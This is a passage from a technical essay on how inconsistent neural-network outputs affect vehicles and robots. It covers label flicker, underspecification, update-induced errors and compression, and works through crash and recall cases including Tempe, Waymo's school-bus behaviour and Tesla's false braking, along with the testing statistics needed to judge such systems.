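| MapTR, trained for longer | 50.5 | 89.8 | 20.4% |
| PivotNet | 57.1 | 100.0 | 0% |
| MapTRv2 | 61.4 | 91.5 | 17.0% |
| MapTracker | 76.0 | 93.3 | 13.4% |

PivotNet was less accurate than MapTRv2 but did not flicker by this measure. Longer training made MapTR more accurate but slightly less stable, while it improved both accuracy and stability in some other models. Adding a laser scanner to the GeMap model raised its accuracy but lowered its overall stability score. Shan and colleagues concluded that accuracy and stability are largely independent.

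*WASABI* (Uchida, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on 16 driving sequences in a lane-detection model that the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility developed in-house. Labels for the type or colour of a lane boundary changed in 3.9% of comparisons between consecutive frames, and the connection between two lanes appeared or disappeared in 0.37%. At the system's design rate of ten frames per second, a given label would change about once every two and a half seconds. Some of these changes may be correct, for example where a dashed line becomes solid. However, the measure leaves out lanes that vanished, because it covers only lanes that the model found in both frames.

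General object detectors are also still sensitive to where an object appears. *ContextShift* (2026) tested five detectors on photographs edited to move, resize or rotate objects. Moving an object reduced detections per image by 9.3% on average. The detectors mostly missed objects rather than mislabeling them. This matters for a vehicle because a mislabeled object still registers as an obstacle, while a missed one gives the planner nothing to avoid.

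Stability scores can overstate consistency. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* combined labels from drone video into a 3D map and found that the labels at each location agreed 95.7% of the time on average. But the drone saw each location only about 1.5 times on average, and a location seen once counts as full agreement. Labels disagreed substantially more at locations the drone saw repeatedly.

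None of these studies repeats the human-checked test of Shankar and colleagues on current models, so it is unclear how much flicker has fallen since 2019. But they show that flicker is still measurable in models intended for cars and drones.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training determines which side of the boundary the training images fall on, but it leaves the boundary's position largely open where there are few images. Suppose every pedestrian in a training set is on a marked crossing. One network may learn to recognise the outline of a person, and another may learn to rely partly on the stripes. Both will score equally well on test images from the same source, but the second may miss a pedestrian on a road without a crossing.

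This is called underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally good models training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a study mostly by Google researchers, distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. If the data strongly favoured the stripes, every network would learn to use them and fail in the same way. With underspecification, networks fail differently depending on arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

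To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's ordinary score did little to predict its score on the altered images.

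Two copies also typically gave different labels for 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of the ObjectNet disagreements were probably between two wrong labels, since the copies labeled only 26% of those images correctly. Copies of a larger network that was first trained on a much bigger collection of images disagreed less often, but pairs of them still differed on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

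The most relevant example for physical systems comes from medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. The probabilities from two of the copies were almost equally reliable for those four types, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type absent from training. The sample for the fifth type was only 287 images, but a statistical check suggested that chance alone was unlikely to explain the greater variation between copies. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could face the same problem, and its original tests would not reveal it.

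### Updates that fix some cases and break others

An update usually involves training a new model, so underspecification applies to it too. Even if the new model is more accurate on average, its errors fall on partly different cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. It compared two copies of a network that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy.

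Average accuracy can't distinguish a careful update from a disruptive one. Suppose a carmaker tests two candidate updates on 1,000 recorded scenes, of which the old model handles 900 correctly:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors that the update fixes | 30 | 70 |
| Correct cases that the update breaks | 10 | 50 |
| Scenes handled correctly after the update | 920 | 920 |
| Negative flips as a share of all scenes | 1% | 5% |

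Both updates raise accuracy from 90% to 92%, but update B breaks five times as many scenes. If one of the 50 scenes it breaks is a junction where thousands of cars have braked correctly for months, they will all start making the same new mistake. Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by all test cases, as in the table. Dividing by the 900 cases the old model handled correctly, the measure defined earlier, gives 1.1% and 5.6%.

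Real updates can resemble update B. Ricci and colleagues trained an old network on half of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, then a larger new network on all of them. On the old labels, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images were negative flips, which the old network had classified correctly and the new one got wrong. The new network must therefore have corrected about 9.4% of the images, so it introduced roughly two errors for every three it corrected. When the new network was the same size as the old one, the error rate on the old labels rose to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images were negative flips.

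Ricci and colleagues attribute many of these flips to shrinking margins. Each new label needs its own region, so the old labels move closer together. For example, a detector may separate pedestrians from cyclists by a comfortable margin. If an update adds "e-scooter rider", some pedestrians will now lie close to a new boundary, although nothing about them has changed.

Small margins don't explain every flip. *ELODI* (2022) notes that some negative flips are cases the new model gets wrong with high confidence. The g/L rule doesn't protect against these flips, because it assumes that the model stays the same while the input changes. Engineers therefore can't find all the risky cases by checking only those where the old model was unsure. They have to run both versions on the same recorded scenes and compare the outputs case by case, even if they use a training method that reduces flips.

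### Compressing or converting a model for a vehicle's chip

Developers often train a model in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic and then compress it to run quickly on a vehicle's chip. They may round the weights to 8-bit integers, remove weights that seem unimportant, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. Each method changes the scores and therefore moves the boundary, even if nobody intended to change the model's behaviour.

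Compression mainly affects cases that were already close to the boundary, which are also the ones most likely to flicker. Suppose all the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1. An 8-bit format offers 256 levels about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. If a score is the sum of 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of about 1, most of the rounding errors cancel out, and the gap between two such scores typically changes by about 0.1. A gap of 1 will almost never reverse, but a gap of 0.05 will reverse in about three cases out of ten.

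Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that converting a classifier to 8-bit integers changed some of its labels, though some of these changes may have corrected errors and so would not be negative flips. Replacing a network with a smaller one carries a similar risk. Yan and colleagues found negative flips in every one of the many pairs of networks they compared, including pairs in which the new network was smaller.

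As Shin's tests showed, moving a model to a different chip can also change its output, even if the weights stay the same. An engineer who tests the 32-bit model on a workstation and then installs an 8-bit version in a car has therefore not tested the model the car uses. For an update, the most useful comparison is between the old and new compressed versions on the car's own chip, because comparing the two originals would miss any flips that the conversion causes.

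## How does an unsteady output lead to an unsafe movement?

A wrong label in one camera frame rarely changes how a machine moves. It becomes dangerous when the software that plans movements reacts to it, or fails to react to a real hazard in time. This can happen in four main ways. The software may lose its record of how an object has been moving, a detector may miss the same object many times in a row, commands to the brakes or steering may keep reversing, or the machine may brake hard for something that isn't there.

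### Lost memory: the Tempe crash

The best-documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, uses the car's data to describe the seconds before impact.

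Uber's system labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal that suited the label and from the tracking history, the places where the system had already detected the object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. When the label changed, the system discarded the tracking history. Objects labeled "other" had no goal either, so the system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

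| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
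| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane the whole time, but the system did not predict that she would enter it until 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then, each time the system changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no known direction.

The history matters because each position measurement is imprecise. Suppose a sensor measures a person's position ten times a second, with a typical error of 10 cm. A speed calculated from two consecutive measurements is typically wrong by about 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking speed, so the software can't tell a person who is crossing from one who is standing still. With measurements one second apart, the typical error falls to 0.14 metres per second, and the software can easily tell them apart. But if the label changes every few tenths of a second and each change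 deletes the history, the software never has measurements far enough apart to detect the crossing. The same could happen in any machine that works out motion from successive observations, such as a warehouse robot whose path crosses a forklift's.

### What the car could still have done

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the point where it hit the woman, and it was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a full stop takes about 42 m:

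1. Braking builds up for 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. The car travels 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.7 m in that time and slows by 4.9 m/s, to 15.1 m/s.
2. At a constant 7 m/s², the car then needs another 15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 m to stop.

The car therefore had 32 m to spare, or 1.6 seconds at its speed, and could have stopped in time if it had started braking no later than about 2.3 seconds before impact. At that moment, the system's latest prediction was that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane.

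At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around an object that it now classified as stationary and partly in its lane. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then did nothing for one second, a designed pause that Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

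The pause probably mattered less than the late recognition. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began, and stopping would have taken about 40 m. Braking built up so slowly that starting at once would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The design also ruled out immediate maximum braking, which the system applied only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

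However, a car can sometimes avoid a pedestrian just by slowing down, which gives her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the crash with the emergency braking it builds into this model, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car missed her in 17 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results assume ideal sensors, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. On the night of the crash, Volvo's braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

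After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's label changes and accounts for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Uber also removed the one-second pause, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on as well. When Uber replayed the crash data through the new software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

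This replay does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because Uber made the changes together. A system that had steadily labelled the woman as a bicycle might still have expected her to stay in the next lane. But the NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that even the old software could use the observed movement of someone away from a crosswalk to predict their path, provided it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. Steady labels would have helped only if they were right, or close enough that the software used her sideways movement to predict her path.

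### Other causes of the Tempe crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the changing labels, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which was streaming a television show and distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

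The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and too little protection against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had gone from two people in each car to one in autumn 2017. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak supervision of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

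Despite these findings, the unstable labels were still dangerous. Uber knew that its system was still in development and would make mistakes, so it relied on the operator to catch them. The unstable labels left the operator a few seconds at most to react, and the operator was not watching. Either stable labels or an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death.

### Runs of missed detections

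A detector can also cause harm by missing an object for too long. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses her in all ten frames of a given second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

In real video, however, misses tend to come in runs. Suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames overall, but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.3%, which is more than 100 million times higher than if misses were independent.

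| | Independent misses | Each miss followed by another 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Changes in the output per second | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability that ten given frames are all misses | 0.00000001% | 1.3% |
| Average time between runs of ten or more misses | 35 years | 37 seconds |

As in the earlier ten-frame example, the flicker rate favours the more dangerous detector.

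The 80% is an assumption. Engineers would have to measure the real figure for each detector and type of scene, and it could be worse. If a detector always misses one pedestrian in ten, say those in dark coats at night, and never misses the others, it still misses 10% of all frames. The probability of ten misses in a row is also 10%, as is the probability of a hundred. Engineers therefore cannot work out the risk of a long gap from a 10% miss rate alone.

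A car can tolerate a longer gap in detection when it is slower or farther from the obstacle. The Tempe car had 1.6 seconds to spare when it was 74 m from the pedestrian, which is 16 frames at ten frames per second. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of missing all 16 is 10⁻¹⁶. If the chance of a miss rises to 80% after a previous miss, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8¹⁵, or about 1 in 280. If the car had first seen the pedestrian from 50 m, it would have had only 8 m to spare, and four misses in a row would have used nearly all of it.

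A fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024 shows how one cause can spoil a whole series of readings. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving itself at about 72 mph, in a mode that requires the driver to supervise, when it hit a car that had stopped in its lane. Two people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes the Ford's record of the vehicle ahead, which it updated five times a second:

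- **2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact.** The system recorded a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped car.
- **1.6 to 0.6 seconds.** Six readings in a row recorded no vehicle.
- **0.4 seconds.** The system recorded a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead. Its confidence was still 0 on a scale on which emergency braking required 5.

The NTSB concluded that the Ford's collision avoidance probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed at night. This was therefore a steady failure rather than flicker, and an engineer who treated the six readings as six independent chances to detect the car would have badly underestimated the risk.

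Speed made the gap much more dangerous. When the first of those six readings came, the stopped car was about 51 m away. At the posted limit of 45 mph, a car with the Tempe system's braking limits could have stopped in 42 m. At 71 mph, even a car that braked at a full 7 m/s² from that instant would have hit the stopped car at about 38 mph. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to a combination of speeding, alcohol or drugs, and disengagement from driving that was probably due to her phone.

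### Commands that keep reversing

Even if every gap in detection is short, a rapidly changing output can keep a machine from completing any movement. The numbers in the next three examples are illustrative.

Suppose the Tempe car's brakes had received commands from a detector that alternately found a pedestrian for two frames and missed her for two. At ten frames per second, the car would brake for 0.2 seconds and release for 0.2 seconds. Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, so it reaches only 1 m/s² before the command reverses. If it also falls at that rate, it averages 0.5 m/s², a fourteenth of full braking, even though the detector is right half the time. At that average, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop, compared with 42 m when it brakes steadily.

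Steering has a similar problem when two good plans conflict. A car can pass an obstacle safely on either the left or the right, and a planner may score the two options almost equally. If small input changes flip the planner's choice every few tenths of a second, the car steers a little to each side and continues more or less straight towards the obstacle.

Delay can produce oscillation even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a controller holds the liquid in a tank at a set level, and the level is 1 cm too high. In each cycle, the controller changes the level by exactly the last error it received. If that reading is current, the level is correct after one cycle. If the reading is always one cycle old, the error in successive cycles is:

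1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …

The level never settles. If each correction is also 20% too large, the swings grow by about 10% per cycle until something limits them, such as a fully open valve or an overflowing tank. Correcting only a quarter of the error each time prevents these swings and shrinks the error to 11% after six cycles, but it also slows the controller's response to a real disturbance. The controller is hard to tune for a model whose run time varies, because a setting that works well when the model's output is on time can cause oscillation when the output is late.

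### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Even one reversal of a decision can be dangerous. In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while it was still signalling. Nothing had changed to make it right to go, so the output was inconsistent.

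NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, describes a case in Atlanta that September. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side while students were getting off.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. It had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but the problem appeared only with the new release.

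The case shows why an update needs testing in the complete system. Testing the prediction software alone might not have revealed that its new outputs triggered an old rule at the wrong moment. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The fix does not seem to have ended the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

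At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had responded correctly at first, and the human check reversed that response. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The investigation is still open.

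### Braking for nothing

Uber's one-second pause was meant to prevent false emergency braking, which is itself a hazard because the driver behind may not expect it. If that driver brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. If a car suddenly loses 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 13 m. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 m and still has about 50 m left. A driver half a second behind starts with 16 m and ends up about 2 m from the car in front.

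A Tesla recall shows how inconsistent neural network outputs can cause false braking. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla describes a software update it released on 23 October 2021 to drivers testing its automated driving features. The update could interrupt communication between a car's two computer chips when the car woke from certain standby modes. This made the video neural networks on one chip "run less consistently than expected". The networks sometimes output negative speeds for other vehicles, as if those vehicles were driving towards the car, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking.

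Tesla did not explain how uneven running led to negative speeds, but a timing error could cause them. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is catching up with another travelling at 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 1 m every 0.1 seconds. If the network skips some images and compares two taken 0.4 seconds apart, the gap has shrunk by 4 m. Software that still uses an interval of 0.1 seconds calculates a closing speed of 40 m/s, which gives the car ahead a speed of 30 − 40 = −10 m/s. An ordinary approach then looks like an imminent head-on collision.

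Tesla received the first complaints the next morning, reproduced the fault that day and began sending out a correction on 25 October. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla knew of 39 possibly related reports and no crashes.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation, covering about 695,000 Teslas, into complaints that cars slowed suddenly while cruise control or a more advanced driving feature was on. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead of them, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data fitted Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That pattern would be consistent with a vision model mistaking shadows for obstacles, but NHTSA did not establish this as the cause.

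NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the hazard to be low, partly because the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to create a serious risk. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022, and incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. These numbers are a rough guide, since complaints also rose and fell with publicity. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

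False braking has had worse outcomes in heavy trucks. In October 2025, NHTSA moved an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks to a more detailed stage after drivers reported that the trucks braked with no apparent obstruction ahead (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). Of 347 reports that may relate to the problem, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only 5 mph, which by the same calculation would leave a following driver about 3 m less room.

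NHTSA does not say whether a trained model is responsible for the trucks' errors. It found that three versions of Daimler's own braking system failed at similar rates, while another supplier's system, fitted to the same truck models, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that the cause is the design of Daimler's system, not the trucks or the roads they use.

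## What does inconsistency undermine beyond the single decision?

Inconsistent outputs can cause trouble even if they never cause a dangerous movement. Engineers call a machine safe partly because it passed tests and they expect every copy to behave like the one they tested. They also expect duplicate channels to expose a fault, and a replay of the recorded data to explain any accident. These expectations are based on machines that respond to the same situation in the same way.

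### What clean test runs show

Engineers need to test a deterministic model on a recorded scene only once, but a nondeterministic model that passes may fail on the next run, so they have to estimate how often it fails.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually count a result as surprising if its probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

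| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate that remains possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

With about 30 or more clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. Each limit applies to only one scene, so the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of scenes. To show that a model fails no more than 1% of the time on each of 1,000 recorded scenes, engineers need about 300 clean runs of every scene, or 300,000 in all, whereas a deterministic model needs one run per scene, or 1,000.

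A long run without failures is also easier to get by luck than it looks. A robot that succeeds in 98% of attempts has a 36% chance of completing 50 in a row. A developer who repeats the 50-attempt test until the robot passes will need fewer than three tests on average. Testers therefore have to fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

Comparing two versions is harder still. Suppose an update raises the failure rate on one scene from 2% to 10%. In ten replays, the new version has a 35% chance of never failing, and the old version has an 18% chance of failing at least once. Engineers who rely on ten replays will often miss a fivefold increase in the failure rate, and they will sometimes prefer the worse version.

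Even the strongest current models can answer a question correctly once and then fail on a repeat or a close variant. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant.

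A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would still score 97% on repeated tries, so a single-try score of 97% does not by itself imply such a drop. When Kelly and colleagues counted the best of several tries, the top five models scored 100%, so they could solve the tasks but did not do so consistently.

The figures do not carry over directly to machines. Each question needs one answer, without closed-loop control, and the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model had failed, which makes the set harder than ordinary use. The pattern of errors is still relevant to a machine with a camera, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

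### One tested car and the rest of the fleet

Thousands of clean runs on one car are weak evidence about other cars if cars of the same model behave differently. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, tested three 2018 Model 3 cars picked at random from a car-sharing service in North Carolina. In one test, each car drove at 25 mph on a closed track with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, in control. A painted line moved the right-hand lane to the left, and seven traffic cones blocked the old lane. The driver, acting distracted, steered away only when the car was about to hit the cones.

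| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the car avoided every cone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trials in which the car sounded an alarm | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Software version | 2020.4.1 | 2020.12 | 2020.4.1 or 2020.8.1 |
| Onboard computer | Standard | Newer "full self-driving" chip | Standard |

The steering results are very unlikely to be luck. If all three cars had the same two-in-three chance of avoiding the cones, a given car would fail all ten trials about once in 59,000 attempts. The alarm counts are weaker evidence of a difference between cars, since differences of that size often arise by chance in ten trials (p = 0.18). But each car's alarm was inconsistent, sounding on some runs and not on others.

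An inspector who had tested only Car 1 would have recorded a perfect score, and one who had tested only Car 2 would have recorded complete failure. Neither would have seen the steering vary, however many times they repeated the test. Inspectors have to test more cars to find out how much the cars differ, because repeated runs on one car measure only that car's consistency. If 5% of a fleet has a serious weakness, inspectors need to test 59 randomly chosen cars for a 95% chance of including at least one with the weakness.

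The study can't explain why Car 2 was different. It ran different software, had a newer computer and all-wheel drive, and had received an update the evening before its tests began. Its owner said that earlier software had also misbehaved for an hour or two after fast charging, and the car had been fast-charged shortly before the track tests. The light also differed between test days. The report's main text and appendix list different software versions for Car 3.

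Bauchwitz and Cummings argue that the difference matters whatever its cause, because certification doesn't consider variation between cars of the same model. This argument is persuasive for an inspector, who has to decide about cars as people drive them, but less useful to an engineer, because a bad update, a badly aligned camera and a different chip each need a different repair. The software is also more than six years old, so the results show a gap in testing, not how today's Teslas behave.

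Another of their tests shows how much one car can vary. Each car followed a track whose lane markings ended before two sharp bends, while the driver ignored every request to take over. After a car's first request, the next warning stage nearly always came 10 seconds later, and the last stage 5 seconds after that. The location of the first request varied far more. Car 2 issued it within about 50 m of the start of the bends in five trials, and only after about 380 m in the other five. At 35 mph, 380 m is 24 seconds of driving without lane markings. The cars still stopped safely in all 30 trials.

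The most likely explanation is that a simple timer ran the sequence and a trained vision model decided when to start it. Tesla hasn't published enough about the design to confirm this, but we would expect this contrast from a system that combines the two.

The same research group found a similar outlier in newer cars. In *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) tested three cars from each of two unnamed 2021 models, driving them at 40 mph towards an inflatable dummy that crossed the track in bright daylight. One model's cars never detected the dummy in 120 trials, another case of steady failure. The other model's cars showed the dummy on their displays in 122 of 123 trials but braked in only 103.

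Nearly all the missed braking came from one of three cars of the same model. The other two braked very consistently, while this one braked in 50% to 60% of its trials (the report gives both figures). It also displayed the dummy about 100 feet later than the others, which is a delay of 1.7 seconds at 40 mph. The researchers had timed the crossing as a near miss, so a car that didn't brake would still have missed the dummy, and a late detection may have left the third car with no reason to brake. In a separate highway test, the researchers suspected that one or more cameras were badly calibrated.

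Two small studies by one group show that copies can differ enough to change the result of a test, and that neither the drivers nor an inspector with a single car would know about the difference. They can't show how common such outliers are.

### Duplicate channels that disagree

Many safety controllers run one calculation on two processors and compare the results. If the results differ by even one bit, the controller treats this as a processor fault and puts the machine into a safe state, for example by cutting power to a motor. This comparison is simple and catches nearly every hardware fault that affects one processor. It works because two healthy processors running the same program on the same data always produce the same result.

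Two healthy channels that run an AI component may disagree because of rounding or timing. Shin found that the processor and the GPU on one computer board labelled 39 of 1,000 images differently. If a car used that pair as its two channels at ten images a second, and the disagreements fell at random, exact comparison would trigger a false fault every 2.6 seconds on average. Even if the channels disagreed on only one image in 100,000, the car would stop for a false fault about every three hours of driving, which is too often to be practical.

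Engineers can accept small differences by setting a tolerance. Two channels that each calculate a steering angle might count as agreeing if they are within one degree. The tolerance hides any real fault that shifts the angle by less than that, which may be acceptable. But a tolerance doesn't work on a yes-or-no decision. If one channel scores a pedestrian just above the threshold and the other just below it, they give opposite commands even though their scores are almost identical. Engineers who work on redundant software call this the consistent comparison problem.

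One solution is to compare the scores before either channel applies the threshold. If the scores are close, the controller averages them and makes one decision from the average. This helps with a detector but not with a model that chooses between distinct plans. Suppose one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Both plans are safe, but they differ so much that a tolerance would flag a fault, and averaging them would lead straight into the obstacle.

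Each channel also keeps its own tracking history, so a momentary difference between channels can last for seconds. If one channel misses a pedestrian in a single frame, it may drop her from its history while the other keeps her. The two channels then differ on the next frame even if it is clear. Engineers can copy the history from one channel to the other after every cycle, but this also copies any errors in it, so the channels no longer check each other fully.

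Controllers often wait for several disagreements in a row before reporting a fault. If disagreements were independent and occurred at Shin's rate of 39 in 1,000, requiring three in a row would reduce false reports from one every 2.6 seconds to about two an hour. But consecutive images look alike, so an object near the threshold is likely to stay near it, and the true number would probably be higher. Requiring three in a row also delays the response to a real fault by 0.2 seconds.

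The cleanest remedy is to make the channels identical. Two of Shin's devices agreed on all 1,000 images when they used the same integer kernel. That result shows only that the rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%, which still allows a false fault every 33 seconds. The arithmetic gives a stronger reason to expect agreement, because the same integer operations with the same rounding always give the same result. Both channels must also receive the same image at the same step, because a late frame can make their outputs differ.

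Exact comparison then works again, but it detects only hardware faults. Two identical copies of a model will give the same wrong answer, so some designs use different kinds of channels.

### Incidents that engineers can't replay

After an accident, engineers usually replay the recorded sensor data through the software to find the step that went wrong. They can also use a replay to test a fix, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

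If a failure depends on chance, a replay will usually look normal. Suppose a driving model makes a certain mistake in one run out of 200. Engineers need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it shows that the model can make this mistake in this scene, though something else could still have caused the original failure. If 600 replays show nothing, either the mistake is probably rarer than about one in 200, or the replay leaves out something that happened, such as a bit flip or a late image. Checking the repair takes about 600 more replays without the mistake, and more if the mistake is rarer.

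Storing the model's outputs as the system drives avoids much of this, because investigators can read what the model produced instead of recreating it. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in such detail because Uber's car had stored this data. But investigators still need a working replay to find out why the model produced those outputs, or what it would have done if the woman had been walking faster.

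An exact replay needs the following records:

- the sensor data as the model received it, with the time at which each image arrived
- the software version, the weights and the number format
- the type of chip
- the seed, if the model has a random step
- the sizes and contents of the batches, if the model ran on a shared server that doesn't use a deterministic mode

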